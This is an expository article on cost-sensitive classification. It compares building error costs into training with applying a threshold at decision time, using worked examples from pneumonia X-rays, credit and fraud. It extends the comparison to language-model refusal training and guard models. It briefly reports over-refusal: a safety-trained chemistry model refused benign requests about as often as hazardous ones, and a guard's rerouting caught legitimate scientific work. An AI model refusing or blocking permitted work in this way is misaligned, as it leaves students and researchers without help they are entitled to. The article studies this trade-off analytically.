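# Training error asymmetry into models versus applying it at decision time

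## Two kinds of error and two places to set their costs

Cost-sensitive classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with problems where one kind of mistake does more harm than another. An engineer can account for that difference when training the model, or train the model as if all mistakes were equal and account for the difference when turning its output into a decision. Researchers have argued over this choice since at least 2001, and it now comes up again for language models that must refuse dangerous requests.

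A false positive treats a harmless case as harmful, as when a program that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia flags a healthy patient. A false negative treats a harmful case as harmless, as when the program passes a patient who is ill. The cost ratio is the number of times worse a false negative is than a false positive. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, use a ratio of 99 for pneumonia, because a needless diagnosis is an inconvenience and a missed one can kill. At that ratio, a hospital should accept up to 99 false alarms to avoid one miss. The false alarms still do some harm, and *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026) lists unnecessary follow-up examinations and overdiagnosis among their effects.

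Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a certain compound. Most people who ask are students or working chemists, but a very few may want a poison. Refusing a student is a false positive, usually called over-refusal in language models, and helping a poisoner is a false negative. Nobody knows the cost ratio here, though for a chemical weapon it must be enormous. Over-refusal is easy to produce in this field. *SafeMol* (2026) describes a chemistry model with added safety training, which its developers tested by pairing requests for laboratory procedures with both hazardous and benign molecules. The model refused to a similar degree for both. Resemblance to the hazardous molecules in the training data did little to explain which benign ones it refused.

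### From a score to a decision

Many classifiers produce a probability score between 0 and 1 before giving a yes or no. A score of 0.2 on an X-ray means a 20% chance of pneumonia. The decision threshold is the probability above which the system treats a case as positive. A threshold of 0.5 would clear that X-ray, while a threshold of 0.1 would send it to a doctor. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard learning algorithms in effect use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Otherwise, it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

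Moving the threshold can change a program's results a great deal without retraining. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025) reports that one X-ray program raised alerts on about 76%, 53% and 30% of images at three different settings. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the program found 76% of the cases among inpatients at a threshold of 0.208 and 96% at 0.079. At the lower threshold, it also flagged more than a quarter of the inpatients whose lungs were fine. The sample was small, and the increase in cases found could be due to chance.

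All this relies on the model being calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) gives a medical example, in which 20 out of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should go on to have the event.

Suppose the cost ratio is 9, and a calibrated model scores 100 X-rays at 20%. Twenty of these patients have pneumonia and eighty do not. If the hospital flags all of them, it makes 80 false positives, at a cost of 80. If it flags none, it makes 20 false negatives, at a cost of 20 × 9 = 180. So it should flag them. But suppose the model overstates the risk, and only 5 of the 100 are ill. Flagging everyone now costs 95 and flagging no one costs 45, so the same score at the same threshold leads to the wrong decision. (For a calibrated model the best threshold is 1 divided by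 1 plus the cost ratio, which makes 10% here and 1% at a ratio of 99.)

Engineers can't assume that a model is well calibrated. Neural networks of the early 2000s typically were on yes-or-no tasks, but Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, were surprised to find that the larger, more accurate networks of their own day were not. They also compared methods of recalibration, which means correcting a trained model's probabilities with held-out data or a formula. Engineers can therefore still use a threshold with a poorly calibrated model if they recalibrate it first.

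### Costs in training

A loss function gives a numerical penalty to each of a model's outputs during training, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. A common choice is the logistic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. If the patient has pneumonia and the model's score was 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the score was 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. Over many cases, a model gets the lowest average loss when its scores match the true frequencies, so training with the plain logistic loss pushes towards calibrated scores.

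Cost-weighted training makes the costlier error count for more. With a cost ratio of 99, the engineer multiplies the loss on every pneumonia case by 99. A missed pneumonia at a score of 0.2 now adds about 159 to the total, while a healthy patient at the same score still adds 0.22. For a group of X-rays of which 20% show pneumonia, the cheapest score is then no longer 0.2. By a formula that Autor and colleagues derive, it is

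$$\frac{99 \times 0.2}{99 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.96$$

The model is now miscalibrated on purpose, and an ordinary threshold of 0.5 flags the whole group.

Weights are one way to build the asymmetry into a model. Resampling has much the same effect. The engineer copies pneumonia X-rays or removes healthy ones until the training set has the desired mix. The training labels can also be changed. The MetaCost algorithm, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, estimates the probabilities, relabels each training example with the decision that has the lowest expected cost, and trains the final model on the new labels. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, an X-ray with a 20% chance of pneumonia is labeled "pneumonia" for the final training. In reinforcement learning, where a model receives a numerical reward for each output, the designer can put the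 asymmetry into the reward.

Vanderschueren and colleagues (2022), in *Predict then optimize or predict and optimize*, sort cost-sensitive methods by whether they apply the costs before, during or after training. In practice, the most important distinction is whether the costs are applied after training or earlier. Resampling the data and weighting the loss both build the costs into the model's parameters, so an engineer who later wants a different cost ratio generally has to retrain the model or correct for the distortion in its scores.

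### Costs at decision time

Decision-time adjustment leaves the costs out of training. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning software package, describes the simplest version, called thresholding, in which the engineer trains a model that predicts probabilities and then picks the threshold that minimizes the costs. The engineer can also keep the threshold at 0.5 and adjust an unweighted model's scores with the formula above, which turns 0.2 into 0.96. With two classes, this gives the same decisions as a threshold of 1%. The formula is more useful when there are many possible diagnoses and no single threshold to move. In both versions, one trained model can serve a hospital ward and an outpatient clinic that weigh the errors differently.

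With a language model, the user can also write the cost ratio into the prompt. An experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives a model a patient profile and asks whether to screen the patient for chronic kidney disease. The prompt says that failing to screen a patient who has the disease costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as screening one who does not. Someone with accurate probabilities would screen patients whose risk is above 5%, 10%, 20% or 33% respectively. A threshold in software follows this rule by construction, but a language model that reads the ratio in a prompt may not follow it.

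Weighted training gives the same scores as applying the formula to unweighted scores only if both models have learned the true probabilities. But the loss function also affects what a model learns. With a weight of 99, the target score is 0.96 for a case with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for one with a 60% chance, so failing to tell these cases apart adds very little to the model's loss. Autor and colleagues describe this as a conflict between choosing and learning, and in their own experiments, including on pneumonia, leaving the weights out of training worked better.

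### Refusal training and guard models

For a language model, the closest equivalent to cost-weighted training is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice at OpenAI and elsewhere as classifying each request as either safe or unsafe and training the model to comply with the safe ones and refuse the unsafe ones. Developers introduce the asymmetry through the rewards and by choosing which borderline requests to label unsafe.

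Their own alternative also works through training, and it shows how a reward can imply a cost ratio that nobody has written down. One grader scores an answer's safety and another its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product. A fully helpful answer with a borderline safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5. A perfectly safe refusal that suggests good alternatives, with a helpfulness score of 0.6, earns 0.6, so training favours the refusal. A severe violation earns nothing however helpful it is. The effective cost ratio depends on how the graders assign scores, and nobody can read it off the finished model. Such a model normally just answers or declines, without producing a harm score on which an operator could set a threshold.

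The counterpart to decision-time adjustment is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads requests or answers and can block or reroute them. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from the Chinese developer Qwen that label content as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The operator decides whether to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which in effect gives the threshold two positions. What happens to a flagged request is a separate choice. The system can refuse it or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic chose the second option for Claude Fable 5, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that some legitimate scientific work could be rerouted too.

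Refusal training sets error costs during training. A guard lets operators set them at decision time, but it is itself a trained model, so its training also affects the balance of errors. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen team started from a training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and then doubled the share of safe ones. The guard became more permissive and moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. This is resampling, as with the X-rays, and it shifted the balance of errors before any operator had picked a mode. Developers also use training to shift this balance on purpose. Anthropic rewrote its biology guard's rules and retrained it to block fewer harmless questions, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

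A guard takes the decision about harm away from the model that writes the answers, but the costs may still be built into the guard's training data. They can also be applied twice. Suppose one team trains a guard with harmful requests weighted 99 to 1, and another team treats its scores as plain probabilities and sets the threshold at 1% to reflect the same ratio. If the guard has learned its weighted task perfectly, it will block everything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, when the intended cut-off was 1 in 100. A developer who wants to adjust the costs at decision time has to train the guard without them, or undo them afterwards, and check its calibration.

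### What can settle the question

If a threshold can do the job, when does it help to train the costs in, and what does that damage?

*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2010) proves that, as data accumulate, applying a threshold to an ordinary model is the best solution if the model can represent the true probabilities. If the model is misspecified, meaning that its form cannot represent them however much data it gets, a threshold falls short and the best model varies with the cost ratio, so the paper recommends weighted training. Elkan had recommended the opposite for two common families of classifier, arguing that rebalancing the training data hardly changes what they learn. No proof can establish whether a particular network is misspecified for a particular hospital's X-rays, so the two approaches have to be compared by experiment.

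Comparisons of the two approaches are easiest to run on records of fraud, credit and medical risk. Researchers can train the same classifier with and without error costs, then total the cost of each version's mistakes, but results from small models on tabular data may not carry over to large networks. Experiments on deep networks can change only the loss function, as Autor and colleagues did, which makes cause and effect fairly clear for the few image tasks they tested.

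Evidence on language models is messier. Yuan and colleagues compare two pairs of models. One pair differs only in safety training, while the other, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, also differs in architecture, data and general ability. Only the first pair can isolate the effect of the training method, but both of its models have the error costs trained in, so it compares two ways of training them in. Tests of guard models count errors against labels that people or other models gave the prompts in advance, so the count depends on whose policy the labels follow. Deployment reports cover real users at full scale, but their figures come mostly from the company that built the system and seldom include a comparison group.

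## The proof that a threshold is enough for accurate probabilities

In 2001, Elkan set out the short calculation behind the case for leaving costs out of training. It starts from a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and true class.

| | Patient is healthy | Patient has pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the X-ray | true negative, $C_{TN}$ | false negative, $C_{FN}$ |
| Flag the X-ray | false positive, $C_{FP}$ | true positive, $C_{TP}$ |

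Suppose the patient has pneumonia with probability $q$. Flagging then costs $(1-q)C_{FP} + qC_{TP}$ on average, and clearing costs $(1-q)C_{TN} + qC_{FN}$. Flagging is at least as cheap when $(1-q)(C_{FP}-C_{TN})$ is no more than $q(C_{FN}-C_{TP})$, and solving for $q$ gives the threshold:

$$q \ge \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

If correct decisions do no harm and a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. The formula requires each mistake to do more harm than the correct decision it replaces. If a false alarm did less harm than correctly clearing a healthy patient, the hospital should flag everyone and would have no use for a model.

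The threshold rule picks the action with the lower expected cost at every value of $q$, so no other rule that uses the same X-rays can have a lower average cost, however it was trained. Someone who knows $q$ exactly therefore gains nothing by putting the costs into training.

The formula uses only differences within a column of the table, which helps with a dispute about German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants often used to test cost-sensitive methods. Its usual cost matrix has a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 for both correct decisions. Elkan objects that turning an applicant away leaves the bank's money unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both refusals should cost the same. Counted consistently, a refusal costs 0, a default costs 5 and a repaid loan costs −1, because it earns a profit. Elkan's accounting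 is right, but the threshold is 1/6 with either matrix because adding a constant to a column never changes the decision, as Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*.

The costs may also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. By the formula, the bank should refuse a payment of $100 if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a payment of $10,000 if it is above about 2%. One fraud model is enough for both payments because only the threshold changes. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this as a distinct threshold for each record.

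### Base rates and rebalancing

Elkan's two main theorems concern the other route, in which the engineer changes the mix of training examples. Theorem 2, the easier one to start with, shows how a case's probability of being positive changes when the base rate (the share of positive cases in the population) goes from $b$ to $b'$. It assumes that nothing else changes, so pneumonia patients look the same in both populations, and so do healthy people.

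The result is simplest in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such X-rays are among the ill than among the healthy. A new base rate leaves the likelihood ratio alone, so

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

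Say a hospital trains a model on a ward where 10% of patients have pneumonia, then uses it in a clinic where 1% do. The base-rate odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11. An X-ray that indicated a 50% chance of pneumonia on the ward therefore indicates odds of 1/11 in the clinic, or about an 8% chance. The hospital can make this correction without retraining the model. The correction assumes that patients with the same diagnosis have similar X-rays in both places, so it will be wrong if the clinic's patients have milder pneumonia that looks different. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider this assumption reasonable when an underlying disease produces the features the model uses, but not when the model predicts the time until an event.

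Theorem 1 follows almost at once. Suppose a learning algorithm always cuts at a threshold $t_0$, and the engineer wants it to act as though the threshold were $t$. The number of negative training examples should then change by a factor of

$$\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{1-t_0}{t_0}$$

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the second fraction is 1, and a target of 0.01 gives a factor of 1/99. An engineer with 1,000 pneumonia X-rays and 99,000 healthy ones would therefore keep 1,000 of the healthy ones, chosen at random. This multiplies every patient's odds of illness by 99. A patient with a true probability of 1% goes from odds of 1/99 to odds of 1, which is a probability of 0.5, the same as the cut-off.

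Elkan states the theorem in terms of negatives because positive cases are usually rare and people don't want to discard them. Weighting each healthy X-ray by 1/99, or each pneumonia X-ray by 99, is meant to achieve the same result without discarding any X-rays.

### Losses that reward the true probability

Ordinary training pushes a model toward reporting $q$ because the common loss functions are strictly proper, which means that only the true probability minimizes expected loss.

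For an X-ray with a 20% chance of pneumonia, an output of $s$ has an expected logistic loss of $-0.2\ln s - 0.8\ln(1-s)$. This is 0.50 at an output of 0.2, 0.64 at 0.05 and 0.69 at 0.5. Expected squared error is also lowest at the true probability $q$, because it equals a constant plus $(s-q)^2$.

Some sensible-looking losses lack this property. If the loss is the absolute difference between the output $s$ and the truth (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), its expected value for this X-ray is $0.2 + 0.6s$, which is lowest at $s = 0$. Training would push the output towards zero for every case with a risk below 50%. A 20% risk and a 0.1% risk would then get nearly the same output, so a threshold of 1% could not separate them.

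The idea comes from judging forecasters. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits squared error to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic score to Good in 1952. Under either rule, a weather forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 20% must expect a worse score if they announce any other number. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a model that estimates probabilities from data.

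Flores and colleagues build on a result by Mark Schervish, who showed that a strictly proper loss is a mixture of the costs of deciding at every possible threshold. If a false positive costs $t$ and a false negative costs $1-t$, the right threshold is $t$. Averaging the cost of a model's decisions evenly over all values of $t$ gives half its squared error. The logistic loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds, about 25 times as much at 0.01 as at 0.5. Training with plain logistic loss therefore prepares a model for all cost ratios at once. The exceptions to the proof start with models too limited to do well at all of these ratios, which have to do worse at some to do better at others.

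The true probabilities minimize a proper loss in expectation, but training can still produce a model with inaccurate probabilities, such as the overconfident networks that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017.

### The same decisions from a weighted model

Now multiply the loss on positive cases by a weight $w$. The expected logistic loss becomes $-wq\ln s - (1-q)\ln(1-s)$. Its slope is zero where $wq/s = (1-q)/(1-s)$, which gives the best output:

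$$s = \frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

This formula turned 0.2 into 0.96 at a weight of 99. The output's odds are $w$ times the true odds, which is Theorem 2 with the weight in place of a change in base rate. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove that weighting any differentiable strictly proper loss leads to the same best output, so switching to squared error doesn't remove the distortion.

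The output equals 0.5 exactly when $wq = 1-q$, that is, when $q = 1/(1+w)$. For a weight of 99, this is Elkan's threshold of 0.01. The table compares the two routes, and its last column shows the effect of using both.

| True probability | Weighted output | True probability, cut at 0.01 | Weighted output, cut at 0.5 | Weighted output, cut at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0098 | clear | clear | clear |
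| 0.1% | 0.09 | clear | clear | flag |
| 0.5% | 0.33 | clear | clear | flag |
| 1% | 0.50 | flag | flag | flag |
| 5% | 0.84 | flag | flag | flag |
| 20% | 0.96 | flag | flag | flag |

The two routes agree on every patient. But the weighted model no longer reports probabilities, and a doctor who took 0.84 to mean an 84% chance of pneumonia would be badly misled about a patient whose risk is 5%. Anyone who knows the weight can undo the distortion. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the inverse as

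$$q = \frac{s}{w-(w-1)s}$$

and warns that the original formula describes an ideal output and does not certify that a trained model is calibrated.

Caplin and colleagues checked the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia with positive cases weighted 1, 9 and 99 times as heavily as negative ones. Only the equally weighted networks gave calibrated scores. The others overstated the risk by about as much as the formula predicts, and applying the formula's inverse brought their scores into line with the observed rates. The researchers averaged the scores of 80 networks for each image and think this probably improved the fit, so a single network could match the theory less well. The inverse corrects only the scale of the scores, so it can't restore distinctions between patients that a weighted network never learned.

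The *mlr Tutorial* compares the cost of decisions made using logistic regression on German Credit. With a threshold of 0.5, the average cost per applicant was 0.852. Rejecting everyone would have cost less, 0.70, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants were good risks. Moving the threshold to 1/6 reduced the cost to 0.558, and training with a weight of 5 reduced it to 0.526. The gap between those last two figures is too small to favour either method on one dataset of this size. In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, Maloof (2003) similarly found that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost matrix all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier finds against the share of negatives it wrongly flags. The three methods therefore offered the same trade-offs, though Maloof made the comparison with resampling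 in only one domain.

### Counting the costs twice

The last column of the table shows the same error as the guard model for which one team weighted the training errors and another set the decision threshold at 1%. Each step treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so together they make the system behave as if a miss were 99 × 99, or 9,801, times as bad.

Consider 1,000 X-rays, each with a true 0.1% probability of illness, so that one patient is ill. Clearing them all gives a loss of 99 from the one missed case, while flagging them all gives a loss of 999 from the false alarms. The doubly adjusted system flags them all, so its loss is about ten times that of clearing everyone, by the hospital's own weighting of errors.

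People can make this mistake without intending to put costs into training. Ling and Sheng note that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the share of positive cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of a false negative. Engineers often balance a training set just because one class is rare. If 1% of the original cases were positive and the balanced set is half positive, they have given positive cases a weight of 99, and a colleague who later sets the threshold from the costs will count the costs twice. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 is no safer, because a disease's rarity then determines the effective cost ratio. The ratio would be 99 for a disease that affects 1% of patients and 9 for one that affects 10%, even if missing either did the same harm. Autor and colleagues likewise observe that whether balancing gives the right incentives depends on the costs and on the data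 the model will be used on.

An engineer who doesn't want to convert the scores back to probabilities can instead split the intended ratio into two factors, applying one as a training weight and the other through the threshold. For a ratio of 99, a training weight of 9 leaves a factor of 11, which gives a threshold of about 0.083.

### Elkan's advice to learn from the data as given

If the two approaches agree in theory, the choice between them depends on how rebalancing affects learning algorithms in practice. Elkan's view that rebalancing hardly matters is based on two families of algorithms, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees.

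A Bayesian classifier learns separate descriptions of positive and negative cases, then combines them with the base rate. Changing the number of negatives changes the base rate but not the descriptions, so there is little reason to expect better decisions. The most common version, naive Bayes, treats the features within each class as independent. Its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, but it usually ranks cases correctly. Elkan therefore recommends finding a suitable threshold from data, and expects no such benefit from rebalancing the training set and using a threshold of 0.5.

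A decision tree grows by repeatedly choosing the feature that divides the cases into the purest groups. Elkan proves that the class mix does not affect this choice if impurity is measured by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of positives in a group, because the overall class shares then multiply every feature's score by the same number. The class mix can affect the choice under other measures, such as the widely used Gini index, but these have a similar shape and Elkan expects the effect to be small.

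Rebalancing does affect pruning, which cuts back a grown tree. When positive cases are rare and the data are not rebalanced, the standard C4.5 algorithm often prunes the whole tree down to a single node that classifies every case as negative. Elkan recommends leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probabilities instead, so that a branch reached by three training cases, all positive, does not get a probability of 1. A common smoothing formula adds one imaginary case of each class, which gives 4/5.

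The resulting advice is to train on the data as they come, smooth the probabilities if necessary, and account for how serious each type of error is only when making the decision. The argument is persuasive for the two families it covers, but it does not automatically apply to logistic regression or neural networks. These fit one function to both classes together, so a weight can change that function.

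### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a correct probability for each case, costs known at decision time, a score the decision-maker can read, and a fixed set of actions.

A calibrated model can still give individual patients the wrong probability. Suppose a model scores 100 patients at 2%, and two of them turn out to have pneumonia. The model is calibrated on this group even if 50 of the patients had no risk and the other 50 had a risk of 4%. At a threshold of 1%, the hospital flags everyone and raises 98 false alarms. Flagging only the second 50 would have raised 48 and missed no one, but no threshold can separate patients who have the same score. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, call this kind of error "grouping loss". They prove that recalibrating the scores and then applying Elkan's threshold is the best anyone can do with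 the scores alone, so any further improvement requires going back to the X-rays.

For a single cost ratio, the model only needs to put each patient on the correct side of the threshold, and errors that don't move a patient across it do no harm. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that if higher scores always go with higher true rates, moving the threshold corrects for miscalibration just as well as recalibrating does. Sheng and Ling (2006), in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, tested this kind of adjustment with decision trees on twelve small datasets, at cost ratios from 2 to 20. A threshold chosen by cross-validation, which tries out candidates on held-out parts of the training data, clearly beat the theoretical one on nine of the datasets. The theoretical formula is right for true probabilities, so the trees' probabilities were evidently inaccurate.

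The costs don't have to be known during training. Perez-Lebel and colleagues count this as an advantage when costs change over time, or when the model is too expensive to retrain or is available only through an online service. Someone still has to supply the cost ratio eventually, and SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Cost-Sensitive Learning* note that in some applications it has to come from experts or be learned. Weighted training doesn't avoid this difficulty, since it needs the same ratio earlier.

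A chatbot with refusal training usually has no readable score, though a guard model can supply one. Elkan's formula also compares exactly two actions. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes traditional cost-sensitive learning for forcing a classification on every case, even when the model is unsure. But the same arithmetic can handle a third action if someone assigns it a cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 99, and a specialist can review an X-ray at a cost of 0.2 and is always right. Clearing the X-ray has the lowest expected cost below a probability of about 0.2%, flagging it does above 80%, and review does in between. The rule now has two thresholds instead of one, and the model needs no retraining. Sending a suspicious request to a weaker language model is also a third action, but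 its cost is harder to state because it depends on how much the weaker model's answer helps an honest user and how much it helps a dangerous one.

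## Theory of the exceptions: limited models and missing information

The clearest exception to the proof is a model too simple to represent the true probabilities. Suppose a hospital's pneumonia model can use only one of two yes-or-no features of an X-ray. Half of the patients have pneumonia. The hospital assigns a loss of 9 to a false negative and 1 to a false positive, so the threshold is 0.1.

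| | Share of patients | Share of them with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A present | 1/2 | 80% |
| Feature A absent | 1/2 | 20% |
| Feature B present | 5/6 | 60% |
| Feature B absent | 1/6 | 0% |

Training without costs picks feature A because its average logistic loss is 0.500, against 0.561 for B. But both of A's groups are above the threshold, so the hospital flags everybody. Half the patients are healthy, which makes the cost 0.50 per patient. With feature B, the hospital would clear the sixth of patients who have no risk. Its only errors would be false alarms among the rest, at a cost of 5/6 × 0.4, or 0.33 per patient. Cost-weighted training picks B, because weighting positive cases by 9 makes the loss 1.213 for B and 1.262 for A.

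The model that uses A is perfectly calibrated, so recalibrating it would change nothing. Moving the threshold doesn't help either, because clearing A's lower group would miss a fifth of the pneumonia cases.

The best feature depends on the cost ratio. When both errors cost 1, the average cost per patient is 0.20 with A and 0.33 with B. B has the lower cost once the ratio passes about 2.3, but cost-weighted training doesn't switch to B until the weight reaches about 5.4. At a ratio of 4, for example, the average cost is 0.50 with A and 0.33 with B, but the weighted loss is 0.935 for A and 0.957 for B, so training with the correct weight picks A. This happens because the logistic loss depends on how well a model does at every threshold, and weighting positive cases only shifts the emphasis towards low thresholds in general.

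If the model uses both features, and they are independent among the ill and among the healthy, the risk is 86% for patients with both features, 27% for those with only B, and zero for everyone without B. A threshold of 0.1 gives a cost of 0.33 without training weights. When the two errors cost the same, the model also does better than either feature alone, with a cost of 0.17 per patient. A better model, where available, is more useful than weights because it works for every cost ratio.

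### Training for the decision or estimating first

In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind for problems such as deciding how much stock to order. One of the methods they compare fits a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and then makes the decision that costs least according to that model. (For yes-or-no outcomes, maximum likelihood is the same as minimizing the logistic loss.) Another method trains for the decision by choosing the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the training data.

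The comparison uses regret, which is how much higher a decision's average loss is than the lowest possible. If the model is misspecified, some regret can remain however much data it gets. With unlimited data, estimating first finds the parameters that fit the data best, while training for the decision finds the parameters that lead to the lowest average loss, so its regret can't be higher. In the two-feature example, the lowest possible average loss is 0.33, so the regret is 0.17 for feature A and zero for feature B.

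If the model is well specified, both regrets shrink to zero as data accumulate, but estimating first leaves less regret. The researchers prove this in a strong sense called stochastic dominance. Regret varies with the cases that happen to be in the training data, and stochastic dominance means that, for any amount of regret, estimating first is no more likely to exceed it than training for the decision. Its average regret and its chance of a very bad result are therefore no higher. Estimating first has this advantage because maximum likelihood gives the most precise parameter estimates that a large sample allows, while training for the decision uses the data less efficiently.

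This proof assumes that costs change smoothly with the decision, which suits stock levels better than a choice between flagging and clearing. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, study problems including yes-or-no classification, and also find an advantage for estimating first when the model is well specified. In their simplest example, the right action changes at some point along a line, and that point must be located from noisy data. Over sample sizes from 32 to 2,048, ten times as much data reduced regret by a factor of about ten when estimating first, but by a factor of less than five when training for the decision. Two switching points that fall between the same pair of neighbouring examples give the same decision costs on the training data, so training for the decision can't distinguish between them. Estimating first can distinguish between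 them because it also uses the size of the outcomes.

Real models are nearly always a little wrong, and the 2023 result reverses at the slightest misspecification. But in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) show that, with a finite amount of data, estimating first can still be less prone to large regrets if the model is nearly right. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare the size of the misspecification with the random error in the estimates, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Estimating first does best when the misspecification is much smaller than the random error, and worst when it is much larger. When they are similar, either method can do better. A flaw that hardly matters with 1,000 patient records could therefore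 decide the comparison with a million, because the random error is about 32 times smaller.

The theorems are about training that minimizes the actual cost of the decisions. That cost jumps whenever a case crosses the threshold, which makes it hard to minimize, so engineers normally use a smooth substitute such as the weighted logistic loss. The two-feature example at a ratio of 4 shows that the substitute can lead to the wrong model. The theorems therefore don't show that cost-weighted training will do better whenever a model is misspecified.

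Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz (2006), in *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers*, study this mismatch for linear classifiers, which separate the two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They find that smooth losses can give suboptimal classifiers even with unlimited data. For the bell-shaped data distributions they analyse, an engineer facing an extreme cost ratio should almost always train with a less extreme one. The two-feature example instead requires a more extreme ratio, since training with a weight of 6 would select the right feature for a cost ratio of 4. No fixed correction works in both cases, so an engineer has to tune the training weight.

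Bach and colleagues do this by training classifiers at many different weights, trying many thresholds for each, and choosing the combination with the lowest real cost. For support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier, their algorithm covers all the weights with a small multiple of the computation needed for one training run. The search includes every classifier that moving the threshold alone could produce, so the best one it contains can't be worse. With little validation data, however, the engineer may pick a combination that looked best only by chance.

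### Losses that concentrate on one threshold

Engineers can also change the shape of the loss function. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, start from Schervish's mixture of thresholds and change the weights to suit a particular cost ratio. One family gives each threshold $t$ the weight

$$t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$$

Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 gives the logistic loss, and setting both to 1 gives squared error. Larger values concentrate the weight around $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 16$, for example, the weight centres on 0.2, the right threshold for a cost ratio of 4. In the two-feature example, this loss is lower for B than for A, so minimizing it selects the right feature, which minimizing the weighted logistic loss did not. The loss is still strictly proper, so the engineer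 compares the model's scores with 0.2 rather than 0.5. If the model is limited, though, its scores may be inaccurate far from that threshold.

Buja and colleagues illustrate the benefit with 4,000 artificial data points on a square. The probability of a positive case rises with the angle around one corner, so the correct boundary for any threshold is a straight line from that corner, and its angle changes with the threshold. The boundaries from a single fitted logistic regression are parallel at all thresholds. Ordinary logistic regression with a threshold of 0.3 gave a line roughly parallel to the correct one for 0.5. Fitting with a loss concentrated around 0.3 gave a line close to the correct one for 0.3.

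The benefit was smaller on real data. The experiment used 724 records from a well-known diabetes dataset and a loss designed for thresholds around 0.9, where a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative. Across 200 random splits for each method, the new loss clearly beat ordinary logistic regression at a threshold of 0.95. The improvement at 0.9 was borderline, and the new loss did slightly worse at 0.5.

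Narrowly focused losses also have drawbacks. They are often not convex, so training can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, and the estimates may vary more from sample to sample. Buja and colleagues think the danger is limited unless the model overfits. They also point out that people seldom know the cost ratio exactly, which is a reason to spread the weight over a range of plausible thresholds.

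They expect flexible models, which can be accurate at every threshold, to gain less from such losses than linear ones. (Networks that fit their training data perfectly raise a separate problem, because changing the weights may then have little effect.)

### Patients who share a score

Feature A's model failed because of grouping loss. Of every 15 patients who score 0.2, 11 have feature B and a risk of 27%, while the other 4 have no risk.

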